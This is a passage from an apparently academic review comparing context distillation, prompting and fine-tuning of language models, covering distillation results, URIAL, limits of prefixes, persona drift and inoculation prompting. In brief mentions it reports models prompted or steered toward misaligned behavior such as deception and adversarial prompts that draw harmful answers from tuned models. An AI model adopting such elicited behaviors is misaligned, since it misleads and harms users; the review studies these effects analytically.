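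Some of the contexts consisted of a model's own experience. The model attempted a problem, wrote down a general lesson without learning whether its answer was right, and repeated this for 30 problems. One lesson was to look for repeating cycles in problems about remainders. The collected lessons raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, from 75.0 to 77.6 percent on competition mathematics. After distillation, the model scored 79.7 percent without the lessons in its context, compared with 78.5 percent when distilled with the older off-policy method. Using full transcripts of earlier attempts instead of lessons lowered accuracy from 75.1 to 70.5 percent on a related set of problems.

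A developer can run the process repeatedly. *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (2026) writes this loop as θ^(k+1) = Internalize(θ^(k), E^(k)), where θ^(k) stands for the weights in round k and E^(k) for the lessons collected with them. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* describes an experiment of this kind on six text games, in which the average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0 in five rounds. The researchers cleared the context after every round, so the weights must have carried the gains. The whole process used only 20 attempts at each game.

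Ye and colleagues also distilled two system prompts that other researchers had optimized automatically, one for medical exam questions and one for "safety". The teacher and student were the same size in each case. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | Model | No prompt | With prompt | Off-policy student | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
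| Medical | Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical | Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety | Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety | Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

In the safety task, the model reads a tweet or another short text, answers yes or no to whether it is offensive or hateful, and explains its answer. The prompt tells it to check facts, recognize sarcasm and other emotional tones, consider several points of view and give its verdict in a set format. The task has little to do with whether a model acts safely, because a model could learn to do all this and still help someone write a hateful message. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) calls safety and alignment prompts prime candidates for distillation because they otherwise have to stay in the context throughout deployment. The scores in the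 table do not measure whether distillation would preserve such a prompt's effect when a user asks for something harmful.

Without the prompt, Llama-3.2-3B scored 30.7 percent on the yes-or-no questions, while random guessing would score about 50 percent. The model probably often failed to give its answer in a form that the scoring software could read. If so, a good part of its improvement came from learning the format.

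### How students outscore their teachers

All twelve students in the table did better than the prompted model they had imitated. Yet Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) call the original model with its prompt the "theoretical upper limit" of context distillation in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*. Snell and colleagues also say the teacher's performance is generally an upper bound, though their own student did better than its teacher at addition.

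The claim is correct about the loss that training minimizes, since a student that brought the KL divergence to zero would get the same score as its teacher, apart from chance. But real training stops short of zero, and the remaining differences can raise or lower accuracy. A student that clearly outscores its teacher therefore does not match it exactly. A score of 76.7 percent rather than 72.2 is better for a developer who wants correct medical answers, but it is worse evidence that distillation reproduces what the prompt did.

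Some of the lead may come from how Ye and colleagues picked their results. They trained for 50 steps, saved the model every two steps, and reported the average test accuracy of the three saved versions that scored highest on that same test. The prompted model had no versions to choose from. With 500 test questions, a score near 72 percent has a standard error of about 2 points, so choosing the best three of 25 versions could add a point or two. That is unlikely to account for the on-policy Llama-3.2-3B student's 10-point lead over its prompted teacher on medical questions.

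For the experiments with lessons, Ye and colleagues attribute the student's advantage to practice on training questions the original model never saw. The student wasn't given the correct answers to these questions, so it can't have learned them directly, but it may have learned to give its teacher's most common answer more consistently. Suppose a teacher answers a question correctly 70 percent of the time. A student that gives that answer 95 percent of the time will score higher on the question without having any information the teacher lacked. On questions where the teacher's most common answer is wrong, the student will score lower. This could also explain how the addition student outperformed a teacher that sometimes made mistakes in its working.

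Students can also outperform a prompted model when the prompt's effect fades. Bhargava and colleagues found that personas given in a prompt weakened over a long conversation, while distilled ones stayed nearly constant. The difference between the two models would therefore not be apparent in short exchanges.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Teacher*, give the most detailed account of how a student overtakes its teacher. They used on-policy distillation to train small models on larger ones, giving both the same context. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks done through text commands, a small version of Google's Gemma started at 16.5 percent, while its 31-billion-parameter teacher scored 68.9 percent. The student rose to 82.8 percent during training, then fell to 73.7 percent. A similar rise and fall occurred in 9 of 11 runs, across several training methods.

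Their explanation is that training repairs the student's weak decisions faster than it wears away its strong ones. In their simplified model, a task requires two correct decisions. The student makes each correctly with probability pᵢ and the teacher with probability qᵢ, and under training with the forward KL,

dpᵢ/dt = λᵢ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)(qᵢ − pᵢ)

where λᵢ sets how fast training changes that decision. The last factor pulls the student toward the teacher from either side, so it lowers a probability that was better than the teacher's. Zhong and colleagues work through a case in which the weak decision changes 40 times as readily as the strong one:

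| | Strong decision | Weak decision | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student at the start | 0.99 | 0.10 | 9.9% |
| Student at its best | about 0.99 | about 0.83 | 82.0% |
| Teacher, and student in the end | 0.83 | 0.83 | 68.9% |

The student's divergence from the teacher falls throughout training, even as its score rises above the teacher's and then declines. Someone watching only the loss would think the student was steadily improving.

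The real runs fit this account. At its peak, the small Gemma solved 57.4 percent of the tasks its teacher usually failed, and it kept over 90 percent of those the teacher usually solved. Most of the later losses were on tasks where the teacher was unreliable. In a parallel run with Qwen models, Zhong and colleagues examined the 25 tasks that the student had solved at its peak and later lost. On 22 of them, the action whose probability fell most lost at least half of that probability within five training updates. They prevented much of the decline by ignoring the teacher when it disagreed with an action that had led to success.

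The same thing could happen in context distillation if a prompt improves some answers and spoils others. Partway through training, the student might have learned the improvements while keeping its own good answers to the rest. Ye and colleagues trained for only 50 steps and chose the best versions, which would tend to select students at that stage. Nobody has checked whether their scores would have fallen with more training. Even a student that scores well without the prompt needs some care over its prompts, since *When Context Returns* (2026) found that restoring the prompt could lower the score.

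Liu and colleagues designed their own method to outperform prompting. The model answers each question twice, once with a prompt asking for harmless behavior and once with a prompt inviting harmful behavior. Each answer is scored by how much more probable it is under the harmless prompt than under the harmful one. Training then pushes the model toward the higher-scoring answer, by an amount that depends on the difference in scores. Because the target is the contrast between the two prompts, training can make the model more harmless than the harmless prompt alone would. On safety questions, GPT-4 rated the trained model above the original model with the harmless prompt 47 percent of the time and below it 18 percent of the time. Against a model trained by ordinary context distillation, the figures were 42 and 15 percent. Since the margins are similar, at 29 and 27 points, the distilled and prompted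 models were probably about equally harmless, although this comparison is indirect.

### What the student learned from the context

In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) tested on mathematics whether the content of the teacher's context causes the improvement from distillation. In the standard procedure, the teacher sees the solution to the problem that the student is attempting. The researchers instead showed the teacher the solution to a different problem, and told it that this text was neither a solution nor a hint.

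Students trained with unrelated solutions learned as much as those trained with the right ones, or more. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, Qwen3-8B scored 28.5 percent before training, 45.0 percent after training with the right solutions and 55.8 percent after training with unrelated ones. Using a single algebra example throughout training raised the score of the smaller Qwen3-4B from 23.2 to 35.8 percent. A version of that example with an error and a wrong final answer worked equally well, raising the score to 36.0 percent.

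Some contexts lowered the score, to 5.2 percent with a trivial example (1 + 1) and to 18.7 percent with worked physics problems. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that the main benefit came from how a substantial piece of mathematics changed the teacher's behavior on every problem. They trained only once under each condition, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the basic finding held for three models and three competitions.

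A prompt that states values may work similarly. A page of principles could make a teacher more careful and considerate in general, and a student could learn that manner without learning anything specific to the principles. Its answers would still resemble the teacher's on most questions. One could test this by distilling a second set of principles, similar in style but different in content, into another student and comparing the two students on cases where the two sets imply different answers.

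### Imitating a different model

Students can learn to act like models that are plainly different from them, as the smaller students in the 2021 experiment did. Kujanpää and colleagues distilled documents into Llama-3-8B from the 70-billion-parameter version, and the small model then answered 82.0 to 93.0 percent of questions correctly, depending on the source. The two models differ in their weights, number of layers and activation size, so the student can't be repeating the teacher's computation step by step, yet it learns to give many of the same answers. This weakens the argument from interchangeability, which takes a student's ability to act like a prompted copy of itself as a sign that the prompt and the training work in the same way.

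Successful imitation is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism the more likely it would be without one. In a hypothetical case, distillation might succeed 95 percent of the time if prompts and training worked alike and 85 percent of the time if they did not. Someone who initially gave each view a 50 percent chance should then raise the probability that they work alike to only about 53 percent after seeing distillation succeed. The success of distillation across different models is a reason to think that it would be likely to succeed even without a shared mechanism.

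In one experiment, Ye and colleagues put lessons written by Qwen3-8B into the contexts of two smaller models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. This did not help the smaller models and could even lower their accuracy. Both improved when they were instead trained with Qwen3-8B as the teacher, with the lessons in the teacher's context. The larger teacher also contributed its general skill at mathematics, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of a better teacher.

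A defender of the shared mechanism could reply that models imitate themselves more easily than they imitate others. Some evidence supports this. Llama-3-8B learned more from a prompted copy of itself than from the 70-billion-parameter model on three of Kujanpää and colleagues' four sources, and Qwen2.5-14B did better with its own copy on all four. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also finds that the strongest teacher is not always the best. When a teacher's reasoning is too different from the student's, the teacher's probabilities no longer distinguish the student's right answers from its wrong ones, and training on them can harm the student.

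But a prompted copy of the student has advantages as a teacher regardless of how the prompt works. It writes in the student's style, and its predictions already match the student's on most tokens before training begins. Kujanpää and colleagues think that differences in style explain their results, because when the teacher is a larger model, part of the student's training goes into copying how the teacher writes. To show that a shared mechanism also helps, an experiment would have to compare the prompted copy with an unprompted teacher that has different weights but starts just as close to the student, and find that the student still learns faster from the copy.

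## How much trained behavior a prompt can reproduce

Distillation moves behavior from a prompt into the weights. If prompted and trained behavior are interchangeable, a prompt should also be able to give a model the behavior that developers usually train into it. Developers often release a base model, which has had only pre-training, alongside a version tuned to act as an assistant, so researchers can test this fairly cleanly by prompting the base model and comparing it with the tuned one.

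### Which tokens assistant training changes

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander et al., 2023) measured how assistant training changes a model's choice of tokens. The tuned model answered each question by always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the question and the tuned model's answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. Across 1,000 questions, the base Llama-2-7B model ranked that token first 77.7 percent of the time and in its top three 92.2 percent of the time. Most of the remaining tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", or belonged to refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot". When the answer to a question was "Chihuahua", the base model also ranked that word first.

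Lin and colleagues took this as support for the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that models acquire their knowledge in pre-training and that assistant training mainly teaches them a style of answering. But the method makes the two models look more alike than they are. At each position, the base model continues from the tuned model's answer so far, which works as a prompt. A base model might follow a question with another question, but it will probably continue an answer that already starts "Thank you for asking! The". Consistent with this, the two models' predictions differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

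A small share of tokens can also change behavior a lot. In a 250-token answer, the remaining 7.8 percent is about 20 tokens, and one of them may be the "sorry" that begins a refusal. Llama-2-7B scored 1.57 out of 5 for safety when it received only a question in a simple template, while the tuned version scored 5.00.

### Three examples in place of training

Lin and colleagues then tried to get an assistant's behavior from base models with a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, which contains a paragraph of rules and three example answers. The rules come from the system prompt of a tuned Llama model, and the answers imitate a layout ChatGPT often uses, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a summary. In one example, of a kind missing from the 2021 prompt, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The assistant sympathizes, explains what is wrong with the idea and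 suggests better ones.

GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers to 1,000 requests from 1 to 5 on six qualities, one of which was safety.

| Base model | Average, no examples | Average, URIAL | Average, tuned version | Safety, URIAL | Safety, tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 | 4.29 | 5.00 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 | 4.96 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 | 4.92 | 4.75 |

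URIAL outscored the official tuning on two of the three models. Using eight examples instead of three raised Llama-2-7B's safety score to 4.97 but made its answers less helpful. The safety scores come from 200 single requests, so they don't show how safely a prompted model responds to someone who keeps trying. Lin and colleagues thought that coding, mathematics and agent tasks might still require tuning.

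### Newer models and follow-up questions

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried the same prompt on more models. They used MT-Bench, a benchmark in which GPT-4 grades a model's answers to a question and a follow-up on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Base model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
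|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On first answers, the prompt beat the official tuning only for Mistral-7B v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had tested. The gap is much larger for the newer models, probably because their developers had gotten better at tuning. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the first-answer score rose by 0.1 points with the prompt and by 1.6 points with tuning.

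The prompt also contributed less than it had seemed to. Lin and colleagues had the software always pick the most probable token and penalize repetition. With these settings, another version of Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples, 7.00 with URIAL and 8.06 after tuning. The examples affected scores, but the written rules about being helpful, honest and harmless made no clear difference. This is weak evidence against trying to align a model by stating principles in its context, because MT-Bench mostly measures the quality of answers and rarely tests rules about harm.

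Official tuning uses far more than three examples, so Zhao and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which they either put a set of examples in the context or fine-tuned on the same set. With up to 50 examples, Mistral's first answers were about equally good either way. Llama-3.1-8B did better with 3 to 30 examples in its context than after fine-tuning on them, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to catch up. But adding examples to the context stopped helping after the first 10 to 30, while Mistral kept improving when fine-tuned on more data.

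The methods differed more on follow-up questions. Each example contained only one question and its answer. Fine-tuning on more of these examples improved the models' replies to follow-ups, while adding more of them to the context made those replies worse than the base model's. This counts against a learning match, since the same material led to different behavior on inputs it did not cover. But the cause may be fairly mundane, because a model that reads thirty one-question conversations in a row can pick up the pattern that conversations end after one answer, whereas training presents each conversation separately. Examples with two questions raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, compared with 7.73 for the tuned version.

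### What a prefix can change in an attention layer

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) proved in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that fine-tuning can do something a prompt cannot. The proof concerns the attention layers of a transformer, the kind of network behind these language models. For each position in the text, an attention layer outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the positions it can attend to. The weights are the shares of attention given to those positions, and they add up to 1.

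A prefix is anything placed in front of the content. It can be ordinary text, or a "soft prompt" of numerical vectors that need not correspond to any words. In prefix-tuning, developers train such vectors and insert them at every layer, which gives them more control than any text prompt could. The proof covers all three. Suppose the prefix is a single vector s, and position i gives it a share aᵢ of its attention. Then

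A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − aᵢ) Aᵢⱼ

t′ᵢ = (1 − aᵢ) tᵢ + aᵢ W_V s

where Aᵢⱼ is the share that position i gave to content position j without the prefix, tᵢ is its output without the prefix, and W_V is a fixed matrix of weights. The primes mark the values with the prefix.

In the first equation, a prefix shrinks the attention shares of all the content by the same factor. If a position divided its attention among three words as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the prefix takes half of the attention, the shares become 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, still in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. Fine-tuning could reverse the ratio because it can change the weights that produce the shares. In the second equation, the prefix pulls the output toward one fixed vector, and the content affects only how far. A longer prefix can pull in more directions, at most one for each vector in it.

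Petrov and colleagues trained a very small transformer to sort digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91 percent of the time. Fine-tuning it to sort in descending order gave 85 percent accuracy, but training a prefix for the same task gave 0 percent. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and no prefix could reverse that.

Prefixes did much better when the model already had the skill. Another small model had learned four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit. It had no signal of which task was wanted, so it picked among them at random. A prefix could select any of the four with at least 90 percent accuracy. In a deeper model, a prefix could combine two of them, sorting the digits and then adding one, with 93 percent accuracy. On a new task, replacing each digit with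 the number of times it appeared, a small weight update to a four-layer model reached 92 percent accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trainable values got 0 percent.

The proof is exact only for a single layer with fixed inputs. In a deeper network, the prefix changes the first layer's output, which can alter the attention in the next layer. Petrov and colleagues show that this change is still more restricted than the changes fine-tuning can make, but they leave open how far the limits apply to large language models.

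If the limits apply, they fit the experiments with base models fairly well. Pre-training text is full of people answering questions politely and declining requests, so a prompt only has to select this behavior. The limits would also apply to skills, because a model that learns to do something new from its context would be combining abilities it already had, just as it would when taking on values. The proof therefore shows a real difference between prompting and fine-tuning, but it gives no reason to think that values learned from context will fall behind skills.

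### Prompts as universal approximators

Several later proofs seem to contradict this. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) showed that a suitable prefix can make a single attention head, one unit of an attention layer, approximate any continuous function. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2025) proved that there exists a fixed-size transformer that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. These results depend on well-chosen weights, which ordinary training may never produce.

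Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, removed this condition. They proved that a soft prompt can make even a one-layer network with random weights approximate any function in a broad class of smooth ones. Each vector in the prompt encodes a sample input xᵢ and the function's value there, yᵢ. When a new input x arrives, the network's output is close to

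Σ wᵢ yᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

This is an average of the stored values that gives more weight to samples near x, and h sets how near they must be. All the information about the function comes from the prompt, since the random network only provides a way to compare inputs. The new input is also a single vector, so the prefix's inability to change how attention is divided among content words doesn't matter here. The result is therefore compatible with the 2023 proof.

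Storing a function this way can require a very long prompt. For functions without abrupt changes, halving the error bound takes about 4 times as many prompt vectors if the inputs vary along 2 dimensions, and about 64 times as many if they vary along 10. Whoever writes such a prompt must also already know the right outputs. The proof therefore shows that a prompt can fully encode a behavior, but it provides little evidence about whether a page of principles can produce it.

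Prompts made of ordinary text are more limited than soft prompts. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some sets of questions, no fixed transformer can give every possible set of answers, even if the prompt's length can grow polynomially with the answer's length. They also found that if the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt hardly changes the model's average accuracy in predicting it. If the prompt is much longer than the answer, the model gives nearly the same answer to different questions of equal length that end in the same token. For any particular model, these two effects are certain only beyond some length, which could be far longer than anything people use.

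Yu and colleagues also proved that finding the best text prompt is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. When researchers fail to reproduce a trained behavior with the prompts they tried, a different prompt might still work.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* gives a Bayesian account that helps explain which trained behaviors a prompt can reproduce. In this account, pre-training gives the model a prior over tasks, and a prompt conditions that prior. Suppose a model has trained on flips of coins with every possible bias, all equally common. A prompt listing past flips can make it treat the next coin as one that lands heads 20 percent of the time. But no list of flips can make it treat the coin's bias as either 20 or 80 percent and nothing in between, because the flips concentrate its predictions around a single value. Fine-tuning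 can do this by changing the prior.

### Fifty behaviors

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) set out to compare prompting, steering and fine-tuning on 50 behaviors. They describe using all three on Llama 3.1 8B and also prompting a GPT-4 model, but they report no fine-tuning scores. Their results therefore compare prompting only with steering, which does not change the model's weights. The prompt was a single line telling the model who it was. Another model graded how strongly each answer showed the behavior, from 0 to 100.

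| Type of behavior | Prompted Llama | Steered Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a general disposition but can't supply the knowledge to play a particular person. Prompting did well at both. It scored lowest on misaligned behavior, which an assistant's training discourages, so the model may have resisted the prompt. On hallucination, steering scored more than 60 points higher than prompting. But steering also cut the coherence of answers from about 88 to 49, and a grader may well mark a rambling answer as a hallucination.

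### A model told to act paranoid

In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) compared a prompted model with a fine-tuned one. They had a language model write 1,000 everyday scenarios with four possible reactions each, two healthy and two paranoid. In one scenario, a neighbor looks at your house, and a paranoid reaction is to close the blinds because you think the neighbor is monitoring you. They trained models to answer with only the number of a paranoid reaction, so the models were never trained to write paranoid text.

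The training still affected what the models wrote. When asked whether people were trying to harm it, a fine-tuned model described a boss who had gone silent and friends who were spreading rumors. On a paranoia questionnaire, Qwen-2.5-14B put 92 percent of its probability on paranoid answers, compared with 15 percent for a version trained on the healthy reactions. A version trained to choose depressed reactions put only 26 percent on paranoid answers, so the effect was more specific than general negativity.

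Milano and Marocco also told the original Qwen model to "act paranoid". It played the role but interrupted it with notes that, as an AI, it was not really experiencing paranoia, and it often ended by advising the user to seek professional help. They attribute this to the model's safety training. They conclude that a prompt gets the model to act out a role, while fine-tuning changes its underlying tendencies.

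The comparison is too loose to support that conclusion. The paper describes the answers but doesn't count how often the disclaimers appeared or report questionnaire scores for the prompted model. The fine-tuned model had learned from 1,000 examples, while the prompted one had a short instruction. A model that is asked to act paranoid and adds that it is only acting has also done what was asked. The paper calls the prompted model a "base" model, but it was an Instruct version, which had already gone through assistant training.

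### Resistance or a different mechanism

Assistant training could explain the disclaimers even if prompts and training work in the same way. In Marks and colleagues' account, both provide evidence about which character the model is playing. Suppose assistant training has left the odds at 10,000 to 1 against a paranoid character. An instruction that makes the character 100 times more likely still leaves the odds at 100 to 1 against. But 1,000 training examples that each improved the odds by 2 percent would together multiply the original odds by about 400 million, making them about 40,000 to 1 in the character's favor. The prompted and fine-tuned models would then differ because they received different amounts of evidence.

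Prompts can sometimes overcome this resistance. Petrov and colleagues point to adversarial prompts that get harmful answers out of tuned models and infer that alignment training hides unwanted skills without removing them. A longer or better-chosen prompt might likewise have produced paranoid answers with no disclaimers.

Conflict with earlier assistant training cannot explain Zhao and colleagues' results, because their base models had no such training. The amount of data cannot explain them either, since the gap on follow-up questions remained when prompting and training used the same examples. The models must have used those examples differently under the two methods, whether because of the layout of the context or a deeper difference in how they learn. These results concern the quality of answers and may not carry over to values or character.

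A better version of the paranoia experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would give the base and Instruct versions of Qwen the same paranoid choices, once in the context and once as training data. If only the Instruct model showed a gap between prompting and training, resistance would be the likely cause. A gap in the base model as well would suggest that context and training work differently. Milano and Marocco's questionnaire would suit this test because it compares the probabilities of the listed answers, so a model can't add a disclaimer.

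## What happens when the prompt and the training are combined

Zhao and colleagues, like Milano and Marocco, compared a prompted model with a trained one. Researchers can also apply a prompt and training to the same model and see how one changes the effect of the other. If training has already put a prompt's content into the weights, restoring the prompt should add nothing. If a prompt already makes a model behave as some training data would teach it to, training on that data with the prompt in place should change the model less. Each prediction holds in some experiments and fails in others.

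### Restoring a distilled prompt

*When Context Returns* reports on-policy context distillation in 14 configurations across six models and five tasks. After distillation, the researchers tested each student without the prompt and again with the prompt restored. They classify the restored prompt as harmful in eight configurations, because it lowered accuracy and turned many right answers wrong. It still helped in four and made little difference in the other two. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, or games won, in seven of the configurations.

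| Task | Model | Original, no prompt | Original, prompted | Distilled, no prompt | Distilled, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Llama-3.2-3B | 60.0 | 73.2 | 74.8 | 65.3 |
| Medical | Qwen2.5-7B | 51.4 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 63.8 |
| Offensive text | Llama-3.2-3B | 60.8 | 74.1 | 73.8 | 77.5 |
| Sokoban | Qwen3-4B | 5.5 | 43.0 | 51.8 | 40.6 |
| FrozenLake | Qwen3-4B | 65.6 | 75.8 | 63.8 | 52.6 |
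| FrozenLake | Qwen3-1.7B, taught by Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 10.9 | 73.4 | 86.5 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 75.8 | 78.9 | 77.4 | 78.4 |

After being distilled on the medical prompt, Llama-3.2-3B scored 74.8 percent without the prompt, slightly more than the original model scored with it. Adding the prompt back lowered the distilled model's score to 65.3 percent, about 8 points below the original model's score with the same prompt. Over the 500 test questions, adding the prompt back changed about 59 answers from right to wrong and only about 11 from wrong to right.

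A student trained with the on-policy loss could bring that loss to zero and still answer badly when given the prompt. The loss compares the student without the prompt to the teacher with it, so it doesn't measure how the student answers with the prompt. A question alone and the same question after a prompt are different inputs, but the network processes both with the same weights. Adjusting the weights for the first input also changes the answer to the second, and nothing in the loss corrects that change.

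If the student's accuracy drops when the prompt is added, that is weak evidence that its weights lack the prompt's content, because the drop may occur only because the student was never trained on questions with the prompt attached. The drop does show that a student can match the prompted model's outputs when given only the questions, yet fail to match them when it also gets the prompt.

The researchers trained each configuration with only one random seed. Four of the drops were large, between 9.5 and 18.2 points, but the rest were about 2 points or less, and another seed might reverse them. Their second measure, the share of right answers that the prompt makes wrong, is hard to interpret for the games because the models chose their moves partly at random, so a student could win a game once and lose it the next time. In FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B lost 41 percent of the games with the prompt that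 it had won without it, but it lost 47 percent of all its games with the prompt, so luck could account for much of the 41 percent. The medical figures don't have this problem, because the models always chose their most probable token.

### Anchoring the prompted answers

To reduce the harm, the researchers added a second term to the loss:

L_total = L + β E_x [ D_KL( student(y|x) ‖ student(y|x,c) ) ]

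Here L is the original loss, x is a question, c is the prompt and y is an answer. The new term compares the student's answers with and without the prompt. Training holds the answer without the prompt fixed and moves only the answer with the prompt toward it. The constant β, usually 0.5, sets the strength of the term. The term also limits the prompt's effect, because the average change in the probability of a right answer is at most √(D/2), where D is the average divergence. If D is 0.02 nats, restoring the prompt can change that probability by at most 10 percentage points on average.

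With the anchor, the Llama student scored 75.3 percent on medical questions when given the prompt, up from 65.3, and kept its score without the prompt. The prompt also turned fewer right answers wrong in 12 of the 14 configurations. A more obvious remedy, training the student to match the teacher both with and without the prompt, worked less well in the one configuration where the researchers tried it. The score with the prompt fell to about 66 percent early in training before gradually recovering.

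The anchor trains a model to give the same answer with or without the prompt, so its success doesn't show that the weights have absorbed the prompt. The model can also succeed by ignoring the prompt, and something like this seems to have happened with the small student in FrozenLake. That student still benefited from the prompt after ordinary distillation, but anchoring lowered its score with the prompt from 86.5 to 70.1 percent and raised its score without the prompt by only about a point.

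The researchers also compared Qwen3-4B's activations at each layer with and without the prompt, using 16 Sokoban puzzles. The model first wrote an answer without the prompt, and they then ran that same answer through it under both conditions. In the original model, the two sets of activations diverged from the middle layers onward. Distillation reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. With anchoring, the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction, stayed above about 0.997 at every layer.

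The restored prompt moved the distilled model's activations less than it had moved the original's, as one would expect if training had built part of the prompt's effect into the weights. But in this configuration the prompt also lowered the win rate from 51.8 to 40.6 percent. The measurement covers one model and one game. It compares the distilled model with itself, so it doesn't show whether that model reaches its answers through the same activations as its prompted teacher.

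### Prompts that help a second time

Bhargava and colleagues found that putting the prompt back in a distilled model's context often improved its performance. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, their distilled Llama 3 scored 81.0 percent with the solved examples back in its context, 1.4 points above the score Meta had published for the original model with the same examples. The gain was 0.7 points on ASDiv, another set of word problems. Accuracy also rose on a programming benchmark, and the gains in following instructions were often sizable. When they distilled the examples from one benchmark and tested the model on a second, with the second benchmark's examples in the context, accuracy fell by only 3.4 percent at most.

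"Prompt pursuit" is a training method based on this effect. The teacher is the current student with the prompt added, so the target changes whenever the student does. On tests of following instructions, accuracy rose 15 to 40 percent above that of the original prompted model. If the weights could fully hold the prompt's effect, the student would soon have matched the teacher, and training would have stopped changing it.

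The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Prompt often helped again | Prompt often did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the training text | Prompted teacher | Unprompted student |
| Direction of KL | Forward | Reverse |
| Weights trained | Small adapter | All |
| Content of the prompts | Solved examples, instructions, personas | Optimized system prompts, game hints, advice on mathematics |
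| Training runs per result | 3 on the benchmarks | 1 |

Any of these differences might explain the disagreement. Training a small adapter may leave how the model processes prompts mostly intact, whereas training all the weights for 100 steps may disrupt it. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time.

The results may also depend on what the tests reward. Suppose a prompt raises the log-odds of some behavior from 0 to 2, which takes its probability from 50 to 88 percent, and distillation then trains the same increase into the weights. If the restored prompt adds another 2, the probability rises to 98 percent, and a further round of distillation and prompting would take it to 99.8 percent. The stronger effect earns a higher score when the instruction is to always be sad, but on a medical question, exaggerating the prompt's style may lead to worse answers.

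The effects of the prompt and the training could add up in this way even if both work through a single mechanism, such as the one Marks and colleagues propose, in which both act as evidence. A model has no obvious way to tell that the prompt in its context is the one that shaped its weights, so it may count the same evidence twice. Double counting would produce the stronger behavior that Bhargava and colleagues observed. This explanation fits the Sokoban measurements less well, because a prompt whose effect added to that of the training should have moved the activations as far as it did before training.

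### Personas in long conversations

Bhargava and colleagues used an existing test of persona drift, which measures how well a model keeps to an assigned character as a dialogue goes on. They found that prompted personas fade over a long conversation, while distilled ones hold steady. The distilled personas also scored higher than the prompted ones.

The researchers who designed the drift test suspect that the model attends less and less to the prompt as the conversation grows. Petrov and colleagues show that a prefix affects an attention layer only through the share of attention it receives. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 100-token prompt would get half of it after 100 tokens of conversation and 5 percent after 1,900. Real models don't spread their attention evenly, but the prompt still has to share it with a growing amount of other text. The model uses its trained weights to compute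 every token, however long the conversation is.

This is a failure of the output match, since two models that agree on the first answer come to disagree later. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a model treats its context as accumulating evidence, because each reply in character should then strengthen the persona. The user's turns may weaken it, though, and a model may lose track of old text even if it uses a shared mechanism. Under either explanation, the practical consequence for alignment is that values stated once at the start of a long session may lose influence as it continues.

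### Asking for a bad trait during training

The prompt can also be present during training and absent afterward. Developers use inoculation prompting when their training data teach something useful along with an unwanted trait. They add a prompt that asks for the trait, train on the data, and then use the model without the prompt. The model shows much less of the trait than it would have if trained on the same data without the prompt.

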